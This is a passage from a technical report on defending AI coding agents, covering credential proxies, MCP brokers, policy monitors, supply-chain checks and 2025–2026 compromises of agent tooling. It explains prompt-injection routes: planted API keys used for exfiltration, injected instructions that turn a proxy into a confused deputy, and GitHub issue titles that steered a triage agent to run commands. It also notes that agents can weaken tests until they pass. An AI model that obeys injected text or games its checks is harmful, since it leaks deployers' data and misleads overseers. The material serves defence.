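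The model provider's address usually has to stay on the list of allowed destinations. nate describes a second Anthropic incident, in which data left through Cowork, another of the company's agents, whose list allowed traffic to Anthropic's model service. An attacker can exploit such an entry by planting a key to their own account in a file the agent reads, so that the agent uploads data to the attacker's account through the permitted address. A proxy that replaces the agent's key with the deployer's prevents this, provided it removes keys from every part of the request where the service accepts them.

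Thakker checks whether a single agent combines private data, content from outsiders and a way to send data out. One malicious email can be enough to make an agent with all three leak data. He would require a person's approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends anything or takes a consequential action. That safeguard depends on people paying attention. According to nate, Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the figure doesn't measure how often users would approve a harmful one.

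### Credentials the agent never holds

A placeholder credential is a string that the agent uses in place of a real key. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source sandbox, also called Nono, that confines the agent with Landlock or Seatbelt and gives tools placeholders called "phantom credentials". When a tool sends a request with its phantom credential, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real key from storage such as the operating system's keychain and inserts it only into the request to the approved service. The service itself would reject a stolen placeholder.

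Nono also limits each tool call to the files and network addresses that the task needs, and this authority expires when the call ends. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives an example of the problem that this kind of expiry addresses. An agent receives an email token for one task, then starts another that doesn't involve email. If the token is still valid and an attacker takes control of the agent during the second task, the attacker can use the email account too.

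Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also uses placeholders. For ordinary keys, its gateway replaces the placeholder with the real value. AWS requests carry a signature computed with the secret key instead of the key itself, so the gateway signs those requests. Both methods protect only the keys that the deployer has configured, and the agent can still read a password in a project file.

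Short-lived tokens reduce the damage when an agent must hold a credential. Cloudflare compares ordinary API tokens, which a program can use directly until they expire or someone revokes them, with workload identity tokens, which attest to the program's identity. The program exchanges its identity token for a very short-lived access token, and the platform can invalidate the identity token when the job ends. Many services don't support this exchange. If a service accepts only a fixed key, a proxy is the way to keep that key from the agent. Thakker warns that storing a refresh token beside a short-lived one defeats the purpose, since the refresh token can be used to obtain new tokens. He also suggests tying a token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere.

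Tokens also determine whose name appears in a service's records. If an agent borrows Ana's login, GitHub can't distinguish its actions from hers, and the agent gets all of her access. Thakker proposes giving every agent its own identity. An agent that sorts support tickets for the whole company acts only under that identity. An agent that works for one engineer also attaches the engineer's identity to each request, and may do only what both of them are allowed to do.

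### How a credential proxy becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* give an example in which Alice and Bob share a project folder. Alice wants to email a file from the folder, but Bob replaces it with a link to one of her private files. Her mail program runs with her privileges, so it follows the link and opens the private file, which Bob couldn't have read himself.

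A credential proxy is exposed to the same trick. Suppose Ana's proxy hides a powerful GitHub token from the agent so the agent can't steal it, and attaches the token to any request for `api.github.com`. An injected instruction then tells the agent to delete a repository. The agent sends the request without a valid credential, the proxy adds the token, and GitHub deletes the repository.

The proxy itself can leak a key. If it replaces placeholders in requests to any host, an agent can send the placeholder to an untrusted server and the proxy will fill in the real key. The proxy therefore has to insert each key only in requests to the service it belongs to. A service that repeats a request's headers in its reply would also reveal the key, unless the proxy removes it.

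If the proxy accepts connections from any process on the machine, every process gains the authority of the attached token. Thakker told Help Net Security that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority instead of removing it, and so needs an identity for each agent, minimal permissions and a destination list. Agents that share one credential look identical in the service's logs. A proxy that passes the caller's own token downstream creates another place where it can be stolen. Thakker adds that storing the secrets on the same host as the agent only moves them. This is less of a concern if a sandbox hides the store from the agent.

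### Brokers for MCP tools

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) broker controls tool calls in the way the proxy controls web requests. The agent connects to the broker instead of to each tool server. The broker removes forbidden tools from the list it passes to the agent, and checks the tool name and arguments of each call before forwarding it. If the broker also holds the credentials for the tool servers, the agent can't use those credentials elsewhere.

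In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of such checks. It scans tool descriptions before the model reads them, because a malicious server can hide instructions there. It then checks every call against written rules and inspects the server's reply. As a baseline, Microsoft tried 45 adversarial prompts on agents that had written safety instructions but no enforcement, and 26.67% led to a policy violation. The result shows that instructions are weak protection when a model is misled, but it doesn't measure how well the toolkit works.

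An agent's native tools, such as its shell, bypass the broker. Suppose a company's broker blocks the tool that deletes bug tracker entries. If the agent finds a tracker password in the project folder, it can still delete entries from its shell. The broker can enforce its rule only if the sandbox blocks other routes to the tracker and the agent has no tracker credentials.

Where the toolkit runs also matters. Microsoft's launch post describes adding it to an agent with one installation command and a few lines of configuration, and another post says it works "in the same process".

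Microsoft uses that phrase for agents built on its own Agent Framework. The list of limitations describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware" and recommends adding containers and network policies beneath it. A separate guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, also reports that the project's documentation advises running agents in separate containers.

Like hooks, in-process checks can stop a misled model but not a malicious agent program. The host also can't add the toolkit to a finished third-party program unless the publisher provides a place for it. Checks on external agents therefore have to run in a separate broker.

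Microsoft also documents a dangerous default in the toolkit, which allows every action if a developer forgets to load any rules, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Strict mode avoids this by denying any action without an explicit rule. If the toolkit hits an error while evaluating a rule, it fails closed.

The toolkit checks each call separately, so it can't block a harmful sequence of permitted calls, such as reading a customer list and then posting it on Slack. Microsoft plans to add rules about sequences of calls, but they weren't available in April 2026.

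### Strands Box and its event history

Strands Box has rules of this kind. It is in preview on Macs with Apple's own processors, and Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* lists Claude Code and Codex CLI among the agents it can run. As Help Net Security's *Strands Box* explains, Seatbelt confines the agent and four checkpoints handle its actions:

- a shell interpreter for commands
- a Python interpreter for scripts
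- a broker for MCP servers
- a gateway for network traffic

Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who helped design the system, says the sandbox guarantees that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box". His earlier *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) describes the same arrangement, with a gateway as the only hole in the box.

At each checkpoint, a policy engine decides whether to allow an action, and it denies any action that no rule permits. The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026. According to AWS documentation for its hosted agent service, a rule permits or forbids an action depending on earlier events within a time window. The rule identifies those events by the type of action, who performed it, and its inputs or outputs.

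In AWS's example, an agent that responds to technical incidents is allowed to post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. The table applies this rule to five attempts.

| Time of attempt | Successful posts in the previous ten minutes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | Allow |
| 10:03 | 1 | Allow |
| 10:06 | 2 | Allow |
| 10:08 | 3 | Refuse, with an error that names the rule |
| 10:11 | 2 | Allow |

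By 10:11 the first post is more than ten minutes old. The table assumes that the rule counts only successful posts. If it also counted refused attempts, the attempt at 10:11 would fail too, and an agent that kept retrying could lock itself out. The instruction to wait in the error message helps an honest agent, but the limit applies whether or not the agent reads it.

All four checkpoints write to one event history, so a rule can connect actions by different tools. For example, a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a folder of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Another can allow `git push` only after the tests pass, although an agent that is allowed to edit the tests can weaken them until they pass.

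A rule can also cap payments at $100 a day, but this requires a history that lasts all day. In AWS's hosted service, the engine matches events recorded for the current session, so an agent could spend $100 in one session and another $100 in the next that day, unless something else carries the total over.

According to InfoQ (2026), AWS also plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. Schneider showed that a monitor can't enforce such rules just by refusing actions.

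Strands Box's policy engine and event history don't receive reads and writes to files that the deployer grants to the agent directly in the settings file, `box.toml`, although Seatbelt still limits access to those files. Suppose Ana grants the whole project folder so that Claude Code can use its built-in editor, and the folder contains an export of customer data. The agent can open the export without creating an event, so the rule that blocks web requests after such a read never applies. To prevent this, Ana has to leave the export out of the direct grants, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

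Brooker also acknowledges that Strands Box has a larger trusted computing base than a plain sandbox, including complex interpreters and code that intercepts network protocols. He says AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively, but that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". If that happened, Seatbelt would still restrict the agent's access to files and programs. The gateway is more sensitive because it holds the real keys.

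Brooker also concedes that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write, but says leading coding agents already write them well. A person should still review the rules agents write.

### A Datalog monitor

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, base decisions on what may have influenced an action, not just on what happened before it. Their monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link from each event to the later events that used it. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. One rule reads:

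`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

FORGE denies an action that sends data outside if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Two more pairs of rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels along the links. If an agent reads a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction, then reads a confidential file, and then tries to email a stranger, both labels reach the email and FORGE blocks it.

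The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. A simple chronological history could connect one agent's file read to another agent's unrelated email. The graph connects them only if information may have passed between them. The difference is smaller within a single conversation, because FORGE treats each model reply as dependent on every earlier message the model received. Dogwood is better suited to limits such as three posts in ten minutes, since Datalog has no built-in support for time.

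Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on an agent that summarised documents and emailed the summaries. With only a written instruction against leaking data, the agent sent secret plans to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE it never did, and it completed the harmless task every time. In a drug-safety system, FORGE eliminated 40 unauthorised database accesses over 15 trials without reducing the number of correct answers.

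Enforcement can also help an agent complete its task. FORGE explains each refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake. On simulated airline customer service tasks, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though one model's rate fell slightly. On retail tasks, the average rose from 86.3% to 87.4%.

The largest security test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the results of tool calls. The test had five rounds, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. The table shows results from runs in which the agent program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

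| Additional defence | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools from the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the rules of FIDES, an information-flow system | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with rules about the origin of each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

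The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked the harmful call. Without those, the success rate under the rules about origin falls to 0.2%, and the remaining successes involve the agent's final text, which FORGE didn't check. Compared with selecting tools in advance, the rules about origin prevented about two more attacks in every hundred but lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 11 percentage points. The increase in running time of about 6% that Palumbo and colleagues report is for the median. The mean rose by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds.

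FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. To meet these conditions, it wraps two Python libraries for web requests and the functions that dispatch tool calls in certain agent frameworks. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses these wrappers. The policy engine checks the agent's identity itself, but it can decide only on the actions that the wrappers submit. Palumbo and colleagues treat the model as untrusted but rely on the software around it. With a third-party agent program of unknown quality, FORGE therefore depends on the program's cooperation, unless the host submits the actions from a gateway outside the program.

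### Limits at the remote service

A remote service can refuse a request whether it came through the proxy, bypassed it, or came from an agent on a vendor's servers. The service only has to identify the account or token used, not the program that sent the request.

A token's scope lists the operations that the service will accept with it. For an agent that sorts support tickets, Thakker recommends read access to the queue and write access only to routing and labels. Someone who takes over this agent can use it to mislabel tickets and reveal their contents, but not to issue a refund. For infrastructure, he separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. The agent prepares the change, which then goes through the same review and automated process as a change made by a person.

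Branch protection applies the same separation to source code by letting the agent propose changes on its own branch but not push to the main one. This works only if the agent's account can't turn off the protection and the agent can't access an administrator's token. A push to the agent's branch may also start automated build jobs, so those jobs shouldn't have secrets the agent isn't allowed to use.

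Spending also needs a limit. Thakker told Help Net Security that agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. His policy for coding agents ends a session when it reaches a cost or time limit, but ten parallel sessions can spend ten times as much as one. A cap at the cloud provider or payment service covers every session that uses the account. The cap must block further spending, because a budget alert only sends a message while the charges continue.

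Revoking a token stops further requests to the service but doesn't undo earlier ones. An attacker may have made the agent save an instruction in its memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template, and the agent may follow it in the next session under a new token. Thakker therefore advises revoking the agent's credentials and cleaning everything it could write to.

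## Verifying where an agent program comes from

Sandboxes, proxies and credential limits enforce policy by limiting what a program can do on a particular machine. They apply to whatever file the host starts, even if someone has replaced the original. Supply-chain evidence helps the host judge who made the program and how, and a program that passes this check can still fail the policy one, or the reverse.

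Suppose Ana's agent comes from its real publisher, with a valid signature and a complete build record. A new release uploads the whole project folder to the publisher's servers to speed up searches, and the folder contains customer records. Every check on the program's origin passes, because the publisher meant to ship this feature. Only a limit on files or network connections would have kept the records on Ana's machine.

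Suppose an attacker has altered the agent so that it looks for private keys and sends them to an outside server. Ana runs it in a sandbox that contains no keys and allows connections only to the model provider. The agent finds no keys, and the proxy blocks its connection to the outside server. The policy has worked, but Ana is still running an attacker's program, and it can write a hidden flaw into the web shop's code. A log that shows nothing suspicious doesn't prove the agent is unaltered, because an altered program may wait before it acts.

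### Where someone can change what runs

Starting Claude Code from a chat in OpenClaw involves four layers of software, which OpenClaw lists as its own session control, its ACP plugin, an adapter for Claude, and the software on Claude's side. Each layer can change separately, and so can the libraries it uses.

| Link in the chain | Who can change what runs |
|---|---|
| Source code | Anyone whose changes the maintainers accept, or who takes over a maintainer's account |
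| Dependencies | The maintainers of every library in the program, and of the libraries those use |
| Build system | Anyone who can edit the build instructions or run code during the build |
| Package registry or download server | Anyone with the publisher's upload token, and the operator of the service |
| List from which editors install agents, such as the ACP Registry | Anyone who can change the agent's entry |
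| Protocol adapter | The adapter's maintainers, who may have no connection with the agent's vendor |
| Automatic update | Whoever controls the update server |
| Plugins, hooks and tool servers | Their authors, and anyone who can edit the configuration that loads them |
| Remote model and settings | The vendor, without touching a file on the deployer's machine |

Some of this code may arrive only when someone needs it. OpenClaw's plugin includes the Codex adapter, but OpenClaw may fetch other adapters on first use with `npx`, a command that downloads a JavaScript package and runs it. An administrator who inspects the gateway can't examine an adapter that is downloaded later, when a Telegram user first starts that agent. According to OpenClaw, these downloads fail without network access unless the package is already in the cache. A deployer can therefore install approved adapters in advance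 and then block the gateway's access to package registries.

An exact version number doesn't determine all of the code that gets installed either. The npm registry, the main source of JavaScript packages, doesn't let a publisher replace the contents of an existing version. But a package usually accepts a range of versions for each library it needs, so two people who install the same version of an adapter a week apart may get different libraries. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of every package.

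### What each check proves

| Evidence | What someone checks | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short code computed from a file's contents | Whether the file gives the expected hash | The file is identical to the one that first gave that hash | Whether the original file was safe |
| Signature | Whether the signature on the file matches the publisher's key or certificate | Someone able to sign as the publisher signed this exact file | Whether that person was a thief, and what the program does |
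| Build provenance | Whether a signed record contains the expected source repository and build service | The build service recorded making the file from that source | Whether the source was safe and nobody interfered with the build |
| Software bill of materials, a list of a program's components | Whether any listed component has a known flaw | The list contains no component with a flaw known today | Whether the list is complete |
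| Reproducible build | Whether an independent build of the same source gives an identical file | The file matches the source, unless both builds used the same bad tool | Whether the source is safe |
| Remote attestation | Whether a chip's signed record of the software on a machine matches an approved version | A genuine chip recorded that software when it loaded | Whether the software is safe, and whether someone has taken it over since |

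A hash helps only if the deployer gets it by a route the attacker doesn't control. Someone who breaks into a download page can replace both the file and the hash beside it.

A publisher who signs releases may have to guard the signing key for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. During a release, the build job gets a token identifying its repository and workflow. It sends the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for a new key. The job signs the file and discards the key, and a public log records the signature. Publishers can search the log for signatures they didn't make. However, code that steals the identity token during a build can sign as the publisher.

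In the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework, *Build* defines levels for grading build provenance. Level 1 requires only that a provenance record exist, which helps to catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service to protect against tampering during the build.

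SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that a hardened build service must prevent one build from putting false files in another's cache, influencing a later build's environment, or reaching the service's signing secrets. The provenance built into npm reaches only Level 2. This can expose an impostor package, since its author can't produce a record from the real repository, but it doesn't stop hostile code inside the real build. In May 2026 attackers used this gap to publish 84 malicious package files with valid provenance. Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of their own, but they must then trust whoever controls that workflow.

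Even Level 3 depends on the source being sound. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a June 2026 attack in which malicious changes entered several repositories through an employee's account, without review. The normal build process then produced packages with accurate provenance. To address this problem, SLSA version 1.2 includes a Source Track that records whether a change was reviewed and who was involved.

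The deployer still has to decide which provenance records to accept. A rule that accepts any valid provenance would accept a file an attacker built from their own repository, so the rule must specify the expected repository and build service. Few organisations can check such records for every library they use. SLSA allows a trusted verifier to do the checks and sign a summary of the result, but the deployer then relies on the verifier's judgement.

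A software bill of materials is most useful after installation. When a flaw in a library becomes public, a deployer can search each installed agent's component list for that library. But a dishonest publisher can leave a component off the list, even if the list is signed.

With reproducible builds, a deployer doesn't have to rely on a single build service. Two builds of the same source often differ in details such as timestamps and file order, so the developers first have to remove these differences. A tampered build from the publisher then won't match a clean rebuild. Independent rebuilders can also distribute their own copies, so that users don't depend on the publisher's build service. Outsiders can't rebuild an agent without its source code, however, and the Agent Client Protocol registry file of 28 August 2026 lists Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot under proprietary licences.

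In remote attestation, a security chip records hashes of the software that a machine loads and signs them together with a fresh number from the verifier. The fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Attestation adds little on Ana's own laptop, where the host can hash the agent's file itself. It helps more with an agent on a vendor's servers, because the deployer has no file to examine. But a matching hash means little to the deployer unless the vendor publishes the software or lets an auditor inspect it.

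### From download to launch

Suppose Ana wants to run goose, an open-source agent from the company Block, on Linux. She starts with its entry in the ACP Registry, which left the proposal stage in March, according to Agent Client Protocol's *ACP Registry is stabilized* (2026).

1. Ana saves the entry for version 1.48.0. In the Agent Client Protocol registry file of 1 September 2026, this entry has a download address on GitHub and a hash beginning `fbe2f128`.
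2. She downloads the archive and, before unpacking it, computes its hash with `sha256sum` and compares all 64 characters.
3. If Block has published provenance for the release, she checks it with GitHub's `gh attestation verify` command. She requires Block's goose repository, its release workflow and the tag for version 1.48.0. She has to decide in advance whether to accept a release without provenance.
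4. She unpacks the archive into a folder that the agent can't write to, and records the hash of the program file.
5. She turns off any automatic updater and keeps its server off the proxy's list.
6. At each launch, the host hashes the program file again and starts that same file inside the sandbox.
7. The agent may report its name and version when it connects, in an optional field called `agentInfo` that Agent Client Protocol introduced in 2025. A mismatch reveals an installation mistake, but an altered program can report any version it likes.

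If the hashes match, Ana knows she is running the program from the archive in the registry entry. Provenance also links the archive to a particular version of Block's source code. None of these steps checks that code for malicious features.

Agents that come as npm packages, such as Gemini CLI, take more work to verify. `npx` downloads and runs a package in one command, which leaves no time for inspection, and some packages run an installation script before the agent starts. Ana can instead install the package once inside a sandbox, using a lockfile. She can then run `npm audit signatures`, which checks npm's signatures and any provenance attestations, and have the host start the installed copy.

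### Thompson's compiler

If an agent is open source, a deployer can also read its code. Ken Thompson showed the limits of doing so in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. Many compilers compile their own source code.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He described a C compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program and adds a secret password to the compiled program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he made the compiler also recognise its own source and insert both tricks into the new compiler. An attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and removes the tricks from the source. When the installed compiler compiles the clean source, it produces another compromised compiler, which still adds the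 secret password to a clean login program.

Build provenance doesn't expose a compiler that inserts malicious code, because the build service did compile the published source. Reproducible builds may also miss it, since independent builders who use the same compromised compiler will produce the same malicious file.

David A. Wheeler's reply was diverse double-compiling, which he presented in a 2005 paper and developed in a 2009 dissertation. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its source, and T a compiler from an unrelated project. Write X(S) for the program that compiler X produces from S. The tester computes

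B₁ = T(S)

B₂ = B₁(S)

and compares B₂ with A, bit by bit. B₁ won't look like A, because T generates different machine code. But if A is honest, both do what S specifies, so both turn S into the same output. An honest A that compiled itself from S is identical to that output, so B₂ and A match. If A contains Thompson's tricks, B₂ lacks them and the comparison fails.

The compiler must always give the same output for the same input, and T must not contain a matching trick aimed at S. T can have other flaws that don't affect this test. An attacker would therefore have to compromise two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

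Few deployers will run this test, and most attackers have easier methods, such as stealing an upload token. But Thompson's argument also applies to other tools that process an agent's code after review. For example, many JavaScript agents pass through a bundler that combines and compresses the source files, and a compromised bundler could add code that isn't in the repository.

### The ACP Registry

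Zed and JetBrains editors have had built-in support for the ACP Registry since January 2026, and the registry now lists more than 40 agents. *ACP Agent Registry* proposed it as a "single, trusted registry" to replace the separate lists each editor kept. The registry's documented checks mainly confirm that an agent can be downloaded and will connect.

Anyone with a GitHub account can submit an agent by copying the registry's repository, adding a file that describes the agent and how to start it, and opening a pull request. According to *AGENTS.md*, the repository's guide for coding agents, automatic checks cover the file's format, the icon, the download addresses and the sign-in methods that the agent reports. They don't scan for malware or check that the person submitting an agent represents its vendor. Someone on the project has to merge the submission and may look more closely at it.

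Agent Client Protocol calls the registry a "curated set of agents, including only the ones that support authentication". Authentication here means that users can sign in to the agent, not that anyone has verified where the program comes from. For instance, the entry for the coding agent Amp installs a wrapper from the GitHub account of an individual developer, tao12345666333. The wrapper may be good, and the entry lists that developer as its author, but a user who installs "Amp" from the registry relies on this developer as well as on Amp's vendor.

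New versions appear to get less scrutiny than new agents. ignatov's proposal describes an hourly job that finds new releases and opens pull requests for them. But Ecosyste.ms' *ACP Registry*, a copy of the repository's front page from April 2026, says the job commits updates directly to the main branch, where any change triggers publication. Zed's *The ACP Registry is Live* (2026) presents speed as an advantage because developers no longer have to wait for Zed's extension review. Fast publication helps when a release fixes a security flaw. But if an attacker steals a publisher's account, a malicious release could reach users within hours without anyone at the registry or the editor examining it.

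Releases are also too frequent for most deployers to study each one. In the Agent Client Protocol registry, the Claude adapter went from version 0.62.0 on 27 July 2026 to 0.70.0 on 28 August, and the Codex adapter went from 1.1.7 to 1.7.0 between the same dates.

One broken release can also block updates for every agent. In *ci*, a proposed change to the update job, stefandevo reports that the job failed on every run for several days because the new version of one agent, VT Code, had no Windows archive. No other agent received updates during that time, so any security fix would have been delayed too. The proposed change would skip only the broken agent. On 1 September, VT Code was still at its old version, while other agents had newer ones.

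ignatov's examples point to each agent's latest release, but the live entries usually specify an exact version. The entries for npm and Python packages contain no hash. npm does compare a download with a hash from its own registry, which detects damage in transit but not a malicious release. Of 18 agents with binary downloads in the late August and September files, nine had hashes. Cursor, Devin and JetBrains' Junie were among those without. These hashes protect only users whose host checks them, and a hash computed from a file that is already malicious will match it perfectly.

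Registry entries can also contain arguments and environment variables for launching the agent. In July the entry for an agent called fast-agent set no variables. By 28 August it set `FAST_AGENT_MODEL` to `codexplan`, which apparently selects the model. A host that always uses the latest entry therefore accepts new launch settings along with new code.

The entries for Auggie CLI and Factory Droid set variables that turn off those agents' updaters. This helps keep the installed version the same as the listed one, but only if the agent program acts on the variable. A host can also ignore new entries until the deployer wants them. Harbor's *ACP Registry Agents* describes a tool that accepts an exact version, such as `acp:opencode@1.3.9`, and fetches the latest version only if the user doesn't specify one.

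### Changes on the vendor's servers

Pinning an agent to one version and checking its hash fixes the program's code, but much of the agent's behaviour comes from a model that usually runs on someone else's servers. The provider can replace the model without changing its name, or add instructions to each request before the model processes it. A vendor can also change the installed program's behaviour through feature flags, which are settings the program downloads to turn parts of itself on or off. A flag could enable a new tool or remove an approval prompt without changing the program's hash.

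Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's serving systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Reinstalling or verifying the agent program would not have fixed these faults, because they were in Anthropic's systems.

Vendors provide some evidence about such changes. Several let customers request a dated version of a model instead of a name that always refers to the newest one. Some publish release notes or the system prompts of their own apps. In 2023 OpenAI added a field called `system_fingerprint` to its replies, to signal changes in its server configuration. The customer has to trust the vendor for all of this, and often the agent program as well. Under ACP, for example, an agent can give the host a list of models to choose from, but the agent supplies the labels and sends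 the actual request.

Remote attestation can provide stronger evidence. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, records its server software in a public log. The phone sends data only to servers that can attest that they are running software in that log. The ACP Registry's entries have no field for such evidence.

Deployers can also look for changes themselves by giving the agent a fixed set of tasks every week. They need to run each task several times because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. These tests can reveal a broad change but may miss one that affects only certain users or requests. A deployer can guard against feature flags by blocking the server that supplies them, provided the agent still works and the flags don't come from the same address as the model's replies.

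If the model runs locally, changes on the model provider's servers don't affect it. The model is then a set of files on the deployer's machine, and the host can hash them just as it hashes the agent program. siGit Code, one of the agents in the registry, offers this option. The deployer has to supply the hardware and, in most cases, accept a less capable model.

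## Compromised agent releases and which controls applied

In 2025 and 2026, attackers altered releases of several AI coding tools and of libraries that such tools use. The vendors' accounts are detailed enough to work out which host-side controls and supply-chain checks would have helped. No account describes a deployer who had all of these in place, so most of the conclusions are inferences from how each attack worked.

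### Amazon Q Developer

AWS distributes its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, as an extension for the editor VS Code and as a command-line agent, Q Developer CLI. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration had overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the normal release process included that code in version 1.84.0.

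According to the vulnerability record on security company Tenable's site, the code ran when the extension started and was designed to call Q Developer CLI. A syntax error made the call fail, and AWS concluded that the code had not changed anything in customers' environments. AWS revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

In its first bulletin, on 23 July 2025, AWS credited security researchers with reporting an attempted change and said that no end users were affected. In the 25 July revision, AWS acknowledged that customers had received the code. AWS does not say how many installations there were or how long version 1.84.0 was available.

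The extension would have passed a provenance check, because AWS's build process made it from AWS's own repository. A record of code reviews might have shown that nobody had approved the change. A sandbox around a separately running agent would not have covered the extension, which runs with the editor's access.

### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the only substantive change was a script that npm runs after installation, which installed OpenClaw, the chat gateway. About eight hours later, Cline released a corrected version, 2.4.0, and revoked the token. Rizwan doesn't say how many times the compromised version was installed or who noticed the release.

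The program file in Cline 2.3.0 was identical to the one in the previous release, so a host that hashed only this file at each launch would have detected no change. Requiring provenance would have blocked 2.3.0 but also every earlier version, because Cline apparently began publishing provenance with version 2.4.0. A lockfile would have helped by keeping the user on the version already installed.

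The theft was possible because Cline used an AI agent to sort issues on GitHub. Any GitHub user could open an issue, so an attacker could use an issue's title to give instructions to the agent, which could run shell commands. The agent's job had few permissions but shared a cache with the nightly release job. An attacker could plant false files in that cache to run code in the release job, which had the publishing tokens.

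Security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January, but Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. It then deleted the wrong npm token. npm's management page showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Cline now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

Rizwan considers the user impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That is fair for this incident, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole keys.

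### LiteLLM and Tensorlake

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that gives programs one interface to many model providers. It isn't an agent, but agent frameworks and MCP servers use it, so a release can reach people who never chose to install it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for private keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that doesn't belong to LiteLLM. The second version also included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the theft could begin even if no program used LiteLLM.

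LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in that time. It estimates that 40–50% of installations fetched the latest version instead of a pinned one, based on LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute.

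The number of downloads isn't the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package many times. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) mentions 434,000 affected software pipelines. That is more than three times the number of downloads, so it may include pipelines that used cached copies or never ran the malicious code.

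BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* recounts how an MCP plugin in the Cursor editor reconnected and automatically downloaded a compromised release of LiteLLM to the computer of Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch. Because of a bug in the malware, each Python process that ran the malicious file started another that ran it again. About 11,000 processes used up the computer's memory, and McMahon's investigation of the crash exposed the malware. The download began when the plugin reconnected, not through an action the agent chose, so no permission request would have covered it.

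The attackers had apparently obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system didn't pin the scanner to a specific version and stored the publishing credentials where every build step could read them. LiteLLM replaced the credentials and built its next release, 1.83.0, in a new system with isolated environments.

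The attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI and left the public source code unchanged, so comparing the packages with the source would have revealed the change. A proxy that allows only approved addresses would have blocked the upload of stolen data. An agent with placeholder credentials would have had little worth stealing, but some deployers keep the real keys in LiteLLM's own gateway, and both malicious versions had altered the gateway's code. Users of the official container image were not affected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

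In October 2026, another compromised library showed that an agent sandbox doesn't protect the computer where someone installs it. Tensorlake sells isolated environments for agents and the code they write. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a malicious release of Tensorlake's npm package ran during installation, before any sandbox existed, and tried to steal credentials.

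Researchers detected the release after about 11 minutes, and a clean version soon replaced it. At the package's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have had about a dozen downloads in those 11 minutes. The malware could also erase the user's home folder if someone revoked a GitHub token it had stolen, so responders should isolate the machine before revoking tokens.

### Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace

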